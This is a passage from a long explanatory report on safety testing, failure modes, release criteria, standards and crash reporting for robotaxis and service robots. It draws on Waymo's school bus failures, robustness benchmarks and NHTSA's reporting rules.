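Nearly all driving is routine, but many of the remaining failures in the best driverless cars happen in unusual situations. A factory can fence off a robot and give it the same task all day. Nobody controls what turns up on a street or in a shop, so a machine working there will sooner or later encounter something its developers never recorded.

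### How much is still unseen

Developers cannot list the situations they have never met, but they can estimate how often a new one will turn up. Suppose a company logs 10,000 unusual encounters, such as a mattress on the road or a loose horse, and sorts them into kinds. Some kinds appear hundreds of times, but 300 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 after wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind:

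300 ÷ 10,000 = 3 percent

This works because the next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the log. The removed encounter has a 3 percent chance of being a kind not found among the other 9,999, since 300 of the 10,000 encounters were the only ones of their kind. The next encounter therefore has about a 3 percent chance of being a new kind.

A machine learning system can rarely learn enough from one example, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts this reasoning by setting a minimum number of examples for each kind of encounter. Suppose another 120 kinds in the log appear twice and 70 appear three times. With the one-offs, they make up 300 + 240 + 210 = 750 encounters. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind the company has seen at most twice is therefore about 7.5 percent.

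The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its log, since a broad category like "animal on the road" will soon have many examples, while a narrow one like "horse on a freeway at night" may have only one. A new kind of encounter is not necessarily dangerous, because the vehicle can often handle it by slowing down. The estimate also assumes that the next encounter will happen on the same roads and in the same weather as the earlier ones.

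### Rare events in a large fleet

A bigger fleet encounters rare situations more often. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), while an American motorist drives roughly 12,500 miles a year.

| How often the situation arises | One motorist meets it | A fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 million miles | Every 80 years | Four times a week |
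| Once in 10 million miles | Every 800 years | Every two and a half weeks |
| Once in 100 million miles | Every 8,000 years | About twice a year |

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so as a group they meet unusual situations far more often than Waymo's cars do. But cars that share software tend to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas each human driver improvises.

Most rare situations do no harm unless the system also handles them badly. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, separates the two factors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the formula:

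rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the triggering situation × chance of behaving hazardously when it arises

If a situation arises once in 10 million miles and the software mishandles it one time in five, the mistake happens once in 50 million miles. A fleet that drives about 4 million miles a week would make it about every 12 weeks. A fleet five times as large would make it every two and a half weeks with the same software. A growing company therefore has to keep reducing its failure rate per mile to keep the number of failures from rising.

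### Four ways to fail

Some failures begin with a recognition error, as when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Such errors are worse when the system also fails to detect that its view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance. The software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades the cameras' view and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to this detection might have affected three of the nine crashes.

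A system can also recognise everything that matters and still choose wrongly between competing rules. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, then drove on to avoid blocking them. Possible conflicts multiply quickly as designers add rules. Twenty rules can conflict in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the right answer to each conflict may change on a wet road or near a school. A fixed ranking settles every conflict in advance, but sometimes wrongly. For example, not crossing a solid line should normally outrank making progress, but not when a broken-down lorry has blocked the lane for an hour.

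Updates cause a third kind of failure when they improve one behaviour but break another. A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of numbers, so adjusting them to improve merging may also change how the car behaves at a crossing. Even a change that works as intended can interfere with an older part of the system, as when Waymo's new prediction method triggered its existing feature for clearing the way. Developers rerun stored scenarios to catch these problems, but the collection is least likely to include rare situations. If an update removes a fault that occurs once in a million miles but adds one that occurs once in 10 million, it could look like a clear success for the first two weeks.

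Finally, a company may expand into roads or weather unlike those it has tested. Its log of past encounters is then a poor guide to the new conditions, and the Good-Turing estimate will be too low. Waymo's cars began entering freeway construction zones within months of the company opening freeway rides to the public. Expansion does not necessarily raise the crash rate, however. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over more than 5.4 million driverless miles, though Atlanta's streets probably resemble those of Phoenix more than either city's streets resemble a freeway work zone.

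### Why open settings are harder for robots

Small errors matter more for robots that carry or tidy than for cars, because these robots have to touch things and cars have to avoid touching them. If the shoulder joint of a 70-centimetre arm is wrong by a fifth of a degree, the hand is off by about 2.4 millimetres, which is enough to miss a socket. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that slight motor miscalibration, irregular communication and delayed actuators caused large failures in existing robot control models. Simulation helps less here than with driving. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its simulator treats objects as rigid and cannot fully reproduce uncertain friction, or surfaces that stick and then slip.

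Legged robots must also keep their balance while they work. If a 32-kilogram humanoid holds a 3-kilogram bag 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by:

(3 × 0.4) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.034 metres

The robot has to compensate for those 3.4 centimetres as it lifts, when it may not yet have a good estimate of the bag's weight.

Service robots in cluttered spaces lack much of the structure that helps a self-driving car. Roads have lanes, standard signs and laws that make other people fairly predictable. In a kitchen or a shop, objects bend, spill, block one another from view and change place from day to day.

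Robots also have much less data to learn from. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers. They observe that driving logs may be relatively easy to collect passively, whereas demonstrations for robots are difficult and expensive. The robot company X Square Robot assembled nearly 300 hours of simulated demonstrations for its benchmark *X2Real* (2026), partly by having people steer the arms remotely. The two datasets serve different purposes, but Waymo's is about 1,500 times the size of X Square Robot's. Robot models get much of their knowledge of images and language from the internet, as Morgan and colleagues explain, so a robot may recognise a new object and still fail to handle it.

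### Driving tests with something changed

Researchers can measure these weaknesses by training a model under one set of conditions and testing it under another. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) did this with seven learned driving models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It built 100 pairs of short routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair contained a familiar situation, and the other contained an altered version from one of 17 new classes. The models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the altered routes. The largest losses came when the car had to do something it had rarely done in training, such as wait behind people walking in the road.

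The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine driving quality with the success rate.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a wall across the road | The four best models | About 100 | 0 |
| Put pedestrians in the lane ahead | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |
| Removed the cones from roadworks | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Removed the main warning sign from roadworks | TransFuser++ | 33.2 | 0 |

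PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its collapse at the roadworks. It had learned to change lanes when it detected cones rather than when something blocked its path. TransFuser++ hit obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data. When the models only had to slow or stop for an unfamiliar object, their average score fell by just 7.2 percent, though they often missed low animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

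Moving a model to a new place can be just as damaging. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a model trained only on data from Boston. Its planned paths led to collisions in 0.01 percent of cases there and in 0.10 to 0.51 percent in three districts of Singapore. The move is unusually hard because traffic in Singapore keeps to the left. Letting the model adapt during the test recovered between 8 and 45.5 percent of the loss. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three methods trained in one simulated town succeeded on average only 14.3, 6.8 and 5.8 percent of the time in four others. The success rate alone is a poor guide to danger, because the least successful method had the gentlest collisions, at about 5 km/h compared with 11 for the other two.

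Such a decline does not appear in every test. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added modules that adjust and evaluate a driving model's plans, and the systems with these modules scored about as well in unseen scenes as in familiar ones. How much this result counts against the others depends on how different the unseen scenes were.

These are all research models, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. Waymo's crash record suggests that the best commercial systems are far more reliable than these models. The experiments are more useful for explaining how a learned driving system can fail than for predicting how often commercial systems fail.

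### Robot tests with something changed

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on simulated tasks while changing one of seven things, including the lighting, the camera position and the arm's starting pose. Some models that had succeeded about 95 percent of the time fell below 30 percent when the camera position or the starting pose changed.

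Many of the models barely used their instructions. A robot told to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup tended to reach for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. A spoken or written command would be a poor safety control for such a robot.

Morgan and colleagues found the opposite problem in a model called π0.5. It responded to language, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning cut the success of its two-armed version by 63.6 percent. They tested two models on 28 simulated tasks with 19 kinds of change, and repeated five of the tasks on a real arm with one model. The simulator predicted the real success rates only roughly, but was better at predicting how much each change would reduce them.

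More recent tests show more progress in handling changes in appearance than in handling other changes. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had a success rate that dropped by less than 2 percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, but fell to 9.8 percent when the camera moved. On X2Real's 44 tasks, the best of four models succeeded 53.9 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. Its success rate fell especially sharply on tasks that required memory, reasoning about instructions or fine manipulation.

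### More data and larger models

In terms of the ISO formula, developers can make difficult situations less frequent or make the system better at handling them. Most of their disagreement is about the second option.

The strongest evidence that more data helps comes from Baniodeh and colleagues. As they used more computing power to train larger models on more data, performance improved predictably, including in a simulation where the car's decisions had consequences. Fei and colleagues retrained a robot model on more than 20,000 varied examples, and it improved under every kind of change.

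| What changed in the test | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Position of objects, added clutter | 68.7% | 77.6% |

More varied training data almost solved the camera problem but did little for the starting pose. The benefit of adding variety can also shrink quickly. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a robot model's success rate in new kitchens rose from 29.6 to 39.6 percent when the number of training kitchens increased from 5 to 25. Increasing it from 25 to 2,500 added only 5.1 points.

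Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, describes reliability as a ladder of nines, in which going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about ten times the effort of the previous step, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). The data needed would grow tenfold with each extra nine if the error rate were inversely proportional to the amount collected, and a hundredfold if it were inversely proportional to the square root of that amount.

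Tesla's advantage is the number of cars it has sold. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, estimates that they collect camera data over tens of billions of miles a year. Even 10 billion miles should contain about 1,000 examples of a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles, whereas Waymo's fleet would meet about 20 in a year. Tesla still has to find those examples in its data. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving its driver assistance, and crashes should be easier to find than unusual situations that ended safely. The choice of data also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

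### More sensors and maps

Dolgov accepts that cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers, but argues that "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for a driverless car. In one of his examples, a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian. He has a product to defend, but NHTSA's findings on glare and dust support his argument. So does a statement by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that pets are hard to see at night and that this limits the company's robotaxi service (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

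Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also argues that extra sensors add risk. According to Futurism, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Engineers can settle such disagreements by giving each sensor more weight in the conditions where it works best, but the problem is real. If cameras and lidar each missed one pedestrian in 100 at night, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000. If a tenth of the camera's misses were also lidar misses, both would miss one in 1,000, which is ten times better than either alone. But a car that braked whenever either sensor reported a pedestrian would also brake for both sensors' false alarms.

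Maps show what should be around a self-driving car, so it can focus on what has changed, as Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. They are least useful in a new construction zone, where the road no longer matches the map.

The arguments for lidar seem stronger than those against it, at least for driverless cars at night and in dust. But better sensing cannot correct the error when a car chooses the wrong rule to follow. Waymo's cars had lidar, radar and maps when they passed school buses and entered closed lanes.

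### Explicit rules

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a driver built from hand-written rules, and its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent. The success rate of PlanT 2.0, which also received exact information from the simulator but had learned to drive from examples, fell from 85 to 58 percent. The comparison favors the rule-based driver because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. The results show that rules work well in situations their writers have anticipated, but rules help little with the 3 percent that nobody has seen.

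Waymo combines the two approaches by adding a separate checker to its learned models. Waymo describes the checker as AI-based too, so it is not simply a list of rules. Such a checker can block a dangerous path even if no one foresaw why the main system would propose it. But it cannot help if it also misreads the scene, and it still needs a safe path to fall back on.

### Narrower operating conditions

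Companies can also keep the machine away from situations it handles badly. This works whatever is wrong with the software, as long as the company can draw a clear boundary, as it can with freeways. It is also usually faster than the other remedies. Waymo and Zoox have both restricted their cars within days of an incident, before they had a repair.

Restricting where and when vehicles operate loses a company business and keeps it from gathering experience in the conditions where it most needs it. Restrictions also can't exclude some hazards. A company can suspend service in a dust storm, but a child may run out from behind a parked car on any street where its vehicles operate.

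## What testing should come before and during deployment?

Developers should start with tests that put nobody at risk and keep testing after release, because some faults appear only on public roads. Waymo does much of this and has published its criteria for releasing software, yet its cars still drove past stopped school buses in 2025. That fault is a useful example for assessing each testing method and how a company can prove that a repair worked.

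### From a list of hazards to the public road

Hazard analysis comes first and needs no vehicle. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each cause is and how much harm it could do, and add safeguards where the risk is too high. One entry might be "the car moves off while a child is crossing in front of a bus". Its causes would include failing to detect the bus's stop arm and wrongly predicting that the car is in the bus's way. The analysis can catch a fault before anyone has written the software, but only if one of the engineers thinks of it.

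Simulation comes next. The simplest method is to replay recorded drives through the new software, which lets engineers check thousands of school bus stops overnight and see which decisions have changed. Replay becomes unreliable once the new software acts differently from the old, because the other road users in the recording can't react. If the recorded car waited for an oncoming van but the new software pulls out, the van will drive straight through the car. Developers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but the result then depends on how realistically they behave.

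Closed-course tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, unlike simulation. Testers can park a school bus, move a child-sized dummy out from behind it, and repeat the run at dusk, in rain and with the sun low behind the bus. Each run takes time to set up, so they can do far fewer than in simulation, and they still choose every situation themselves.

Supervised road tests add situations that no tester chose, but few of them are rare. In the 50,000 miles that California requires with a safety driver, a situation that arises once in a million miles has only about a 5 percent chance of occurring. And when the safety driver brakes, developers have to simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't.

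In a staged release, the company installs new software in a few cars, monitors them and then adds more. This limits how many people a fault can endanger, but a small group of cars reveals only frequent faults. Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Carrier Management. Suppose there are 3,000 encounters a week, 5 percent of the cars have new software, and those cars illegally pass one bus in every 1,000 encounters. They would meet 150 buses a week and pass one illegally about every seven weeks. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 reached most of the fleet in about four weeks, before the first known illegal pass.

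### Waymo's release criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether software is ready. The company also applies them before it enters a new area or adopts a new vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The criteria include:

- Collision avoidance. Other road users create a conflict, and Waymo compares its system's response with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the road.
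- Predicted collisions. Waymo combines real and simulated events to estimate collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares them with a human benchmark.
- Impeded progress. Waymo sets target rates for improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles.
- Road rules. Waymo measures violations per mile or the success rate per encounter, which is the right measure for school buses.
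- Field safety. Staff monitor the cars after release and can suspend part or all of the service.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation on each release to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release but cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles between cities and set the pace of installation. In the past, a single event has been enough to block a release.

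Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a Waymo car must stay stopped for a school bus to meet the target. No criterion automatically overrides the others. The targets for impeded progress reward cars for not blocking traffic, but road rules sometimes require them to block it, which Waymo's cars failed to do at school buses. A fixed minimum success rate at school buses, which no other score could offset, would be a clear improvement.

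The criteria partly address the concern that simulations miss unexpected events. Waymo tracks how often it discovers new kinds of scenarios that could cause severe injury. If discoveries become rare, few such scenarios probably remain, by the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate. This inference holds only for the roads and conditions where the cars already drive.

### Safety cases and the standards behind them

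A safety case connects all this evidence to a specific claim. The main standard for writing one is UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to address but sets no pass mark for driving. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", as quoted in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo over the San Francisco power cut, helped to develop UL 4600.

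The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a breakdown. Developers who follow it identify situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from them and keep searching for others. The school bus fault is this kind of hazard, since no part of the car had failed.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, explains how to build test scenarios by systematically varying what the sensors can detect, what other traffic does and how the vehicle responds to its controls. It covers limited-access highways, so it is more useful for testing how vehicles handle closed freeway lanes than how they handle school buses.

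*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in a car's electronics, are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 without a broader framework such as UL 4600.

### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will stay stopped for a school bus until the bus has turned off its red lights and retracted its stop arm. In the safety case, the company divides this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. It should also list the defeaters, which are possibilities that would invalidate the argument if true.

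| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its signals in time | Closed-course runs with several bus designs, in rain, at dusk and with the signals partly hidden | A type of bus or lighting in which it often misses the signals |
| The software applies the right law to each road | Legal review for each state; tests on divided and undivided roads | A road that the map wrongly marks as divided |
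| Staying stopped outranks every reason to move | Simulations with deliberately wrong predictions, such as that the car is blocking the bus | Any reason to move that wins, as clearing the way did in autumn 2025 |
| A remote assistant cannot release the car by mistake | Tests of staff on recorded scenes; a rule that two people must agree | A wrong answer that moves the car, as in Austin on 12 January 2026 |
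| The company will find any failures that remain | Comparison of the cars' logs with video from cameras on school buses | An illegal pass on a bus camera that the company had missed |

The table makes it easier to judge what a repair has achieved. Waymo's November 2025 update mainly supported the third sub-claim. Two months later, a car's software stopped and asked for help, but a remote assistant gave the wrong answer and the car passed a school bus. This undermined the fourth sub-claim. A company that had written out the whole argument would have had a reason to check its remote assistance before announcing that the problem was solved.

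Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. A reviewer should therefore start with the defeaters, the conditions that would undermine the safety argument, and try to make them happen.

### How many clean encounters prove a fix?

The rule of three applies to encounters as well as miles. If a self-driving system encounters *n* school buses without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n* per encounter. A single failure raises the number of encounters needed to establish the same limit by more than half.

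| Failure rate to be shown | Encounters with no failures | Encounters with one failure | Time with no failures, at 3,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | About 475 | Half a school day |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,750 | One week |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | About 47,500 | Ten weeks |

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a fleet with 3,000 school bus encounters a week would illegally pass three buses every week, or about 108 in a 36-week school year. To show that the fleet would average less than one illegal pass a year, the company would need 324,000 encounters without one, which would take three school years. Counting failures can quickly expose a bad repair, but it cannot establish that a repair is good enough. For that, the company needs a stronger design, such as a simple, separate rule that holds the car in place and that engineers can check completely.

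The encounters also have to resemble those the cars will have later. Three hundred stops behind the same bus on a quiet street reveal little about how a car will behave on a four-lane road at dusk. And someone has to notice the failures. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's reports came mainly from automatic cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depended on people seeing the failures happen.

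Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The roughly 20 school weeks between then and early November would include about 60,000 encounters with school buses, at 3,000 a week. If every illegal pass led to a citation, the failure rate would be below 1 in 20,000. If only one in ten did, the upper limit would be 1 in 2,000, which still allows more than one illegal pass a week.

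Waymo's earlier assurances proved unreliable. Austin's school district counted five violations after the company wrote on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the five may have involved cars without the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. That delay cannot explain the pass on 25 March 2026 that the NTSB added to its investigation, as reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The clean record since March is encouraging, but NHTSA needs the number of school bus encounters and some independent video to judge how much it proves.

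### Why the count restarts

An update that changes how the car behaves around school buses resets the count of test encounters to zero, because the earlier encounters tested different software. Koopman makes the same point about mileage. If the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the millions of miles driven before them did not predict how the new software would behave. Waymo's recall notice is evidence that the failures were new, since the fault appeared only with the August release.

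Restarting the count after every update would discard useful evidence. A company can replay its stored school bus encounters through the old and new versions, and if the decisions match, the earlier encounters still provide some evidence about the new version. Favarò and colleagues also allow the use of data from earlier versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". But the company has to compare how the cars behave rather than check which parts of the software its engineers edited. A reviewer looking only for changes to school bus features would probably have missed the August change because it was to a general prediction method.

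As with fatal crashes, frequent updates limit how much a company can show by counting failures. If it changed how its vehicles respond to school buses every six weeks, each version would encounter 18,000 of them, which could at best rule out failure rates above 1 in 6,000.

### Koopman's proposals

Koopman wants companies to decide in advance what would make them take cars off the road, and to involve people outside the company in that decision. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours. Waymo refused, saying its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. His estimate is rough and Waymo published no calculation, so neither claim is conclusive. Koopman also suggested less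 drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

He also proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or to avoid certain conditions. A fixed points limit would be unfair to a large fleet, because Waymo's cars, for example, drive about as far as 17,000 American motorists, who collectively break many traffic laws. A better trigger would be a high failure rate per encounter, or any repeat of a violation that the company had declared fixed.

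Koopman's third proposal is a set of federal driving tests covering school buses, stop signs, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe. The tests would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and make it easier to order a recall when a car that had passed later broke the same rule. They would be poor at finding occasional faults. If a car fails at one school bus in 1,000, a test with 20 runs will miss the problem 98 percent of the time.

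### Who judges the evidence?

Companies usually write their own safety cases and decide whether they are good enough. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 industry white paper, defined acceptable risk partly as risk that the developer accepts. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen, objected that such definitions give developers "an outsized vote". European and UN rules use human driving as an outside baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), but somebody still has to judge whether a system meets it.

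Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an independent German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistance at work. They found that both programmes followed industry best practice.

The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its procedures, but it doesn't show that the procedures catch dangerous faults. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, the same month it was installing the school bus repair, and the remote assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer two months later. The auditors were checking processes, not the cars' driving, so neither event means they did their work badly. An audit that tested the evidence would pick claims from the safety case, rerun the simulations behind them and look for evidence that would undermine them.

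The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) whether a company has passed a safety case audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors". In testimony to Congress, Koopman (2023) called for independent assessment along with government oversight and access to the courts. Combining them makes sense because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also limit what the auditor examines.

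### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, slow approval may lead to more deaths. Waymo's chief safety officer told the Senate that its cars had been in a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over the same distance (Shepardson, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Ted Cruz argued that Congress's failure to set federal rules "is no longer neutral" (ABC7 News, *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*, 2026).

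Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, replied that Americans are dying because the country neglects road safety generally, not because it is cautious about automated driving. Driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and robotaxis are not the reason those countries have lower death rates. He is right that there are other ways to save lives, but a country can use those and robotaxis too, so delay still gives up whatever lives robotaxis would save. Koopman (2024) raised the opposing worry that pursuing hoped-for safety in the long term brings real risk in the short term.

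The harm caused by delay is a strong argument against long, general bans but a weak one against narrow restrictions. Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of that harm. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 12 injury crashes prevented every week, if each mile replaces one that a person would have driven. Grounding the whole fleet for months over school buses would therefore probably do more harm than good. But if keeping the cars away from school buses removed 1 percent of their miles, the result would be one extra injury crash about every eight weeks, most likely a minor one. That seems an acceptable risk to protect children while the company proves that its repair works.

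### Standards for robots among people

Service robots have fewer standards, and some of the most relevant are unfinished. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that carry people and devices that assist the body. A second edition will extend it to service robots in homes and businesses. It was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. CEN's *Robotics* (2024) notes that the 2024 draft set no requirements for robots in road traffic. Unless the final text changed this, a delivery robot could meet the standard and still cross on a red light, as one did in Tallinn.

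For robots that work beside people, ISO/TS 15066 (2016) limits force and pressure on each part of the body, distinguishing steady contact, when the robot traps someone against a surface, from a brief impact, when the person can recoil. Testers can check a robot by letting it strike a padded sensor. The kick in Xinjiang, as estimated earlier, was more than twice as hard as the specification allows for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen. Force limits suit a slow arm that can stop on contact but would rule out most martial arts displays within reach of spectators.

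Neither standard properly addresses a robot that falls over when it loses power. ISO 25785-1 is being developed to address this for industrial robots that must actively balance. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. The standard had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's listing for *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

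Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It therefore won't cover a humanoid dancing at a shopping centre, and many show robots would be excluded anywhere because someone is steering them. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather warned that existing standards overlook both balance and people without training. Both gaps affect spectators at robot shows, who are untrained and could be hurt if a robot falls.

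### What researchers have studied

Research on humanoid safety has concentrated on preventing and softening collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review from the University of Szeged, searched three databases for work published since 2021. It narrowed 3,973 records to 121 studies, 50 of them from 2025. Physical safety was the most common topic, followed by ethical and social questions. Fewer studies covered cybersecurity or standards.

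The review found several gaps that matter for testing:

- Traditional hazard analysis assumes a fairly fixed industrial process and copes badly with unpredictable people.
- Performance benchmarks for humanoids largely ignore safety, so a robot can score well without anyone measuring what happens when a person gets in its way.
- Existing standards assume well-defined tasks and are hard to apply to robots that learn.
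- Research practice is often lax. In an earlier review of people working with robots, which the Szeged researchers cite, more than half of the studies mentioned no safety standard and a quarter reported no safety measures during their experiments.

One group predicted a humanoid robot's fall more than a second in advance, which might give the robot time to crouch or a bystander time to step back.

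The review maps the research without assessing the quality of each study, and it excludes companies' unpublished tests, which may be more advanced. The figure of 121 probably overstates the amount of work on humanoid safety, because the review cites papers with little connection to it, including one on an artificial tongue that detects bitterness.

Organisers of robot shows could run basic tests without waiting for new standards. They could push a child-sized dummy into the robot's reach at random moments and record whether the robot stops before touching it. They could also press the emergency stop while the robot is moving and measure how far it lands from its starting point. By the rule of three, 300 trials without contact would show that the robot hits the dummy less than once in 100 times. A rate near that limit would still be far too high for a robot to perform in front of children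 every day without a barrier.

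## How are incidents reported, and what do the reports leave out?

In the United States, companies must report robotaxi crashes mainly under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and last amended in April 2025. The order covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report near misses, traffic violations without a collision, or the distance their fleets drive. Delivery and humanoid robots fall almost entirely outside the order.

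### Who reports, and when

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. There were 106 of them in spring 2026, among them carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Private owners have no duty to report. When a named company learns of an incident, it works through four questions:

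1. Was it a crash on a public road? The order requires a physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death.
2. Was the system on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended? A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
3. Did anyone die or go to hospital, did an airbag deploy, or did a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user? If so, the report is due within five calendar days. For an automated driving system (ADS), a crash after which any vehicle needs towing has the same deadline.
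4. If none of those things happened but an ADS was on, was there property damage? The company must report by the 15th of the next month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must report cheaper damage too if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else.

The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that its software handed control to a person just before impact. A car at 40 mph covers a third of a mile in that time.

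The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if only through an unverified allegation or a news story. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late or false reports, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla after finding that it had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

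The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June. It removed a one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reports. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or report a driver assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

### A scraped bumper under the old and new rules

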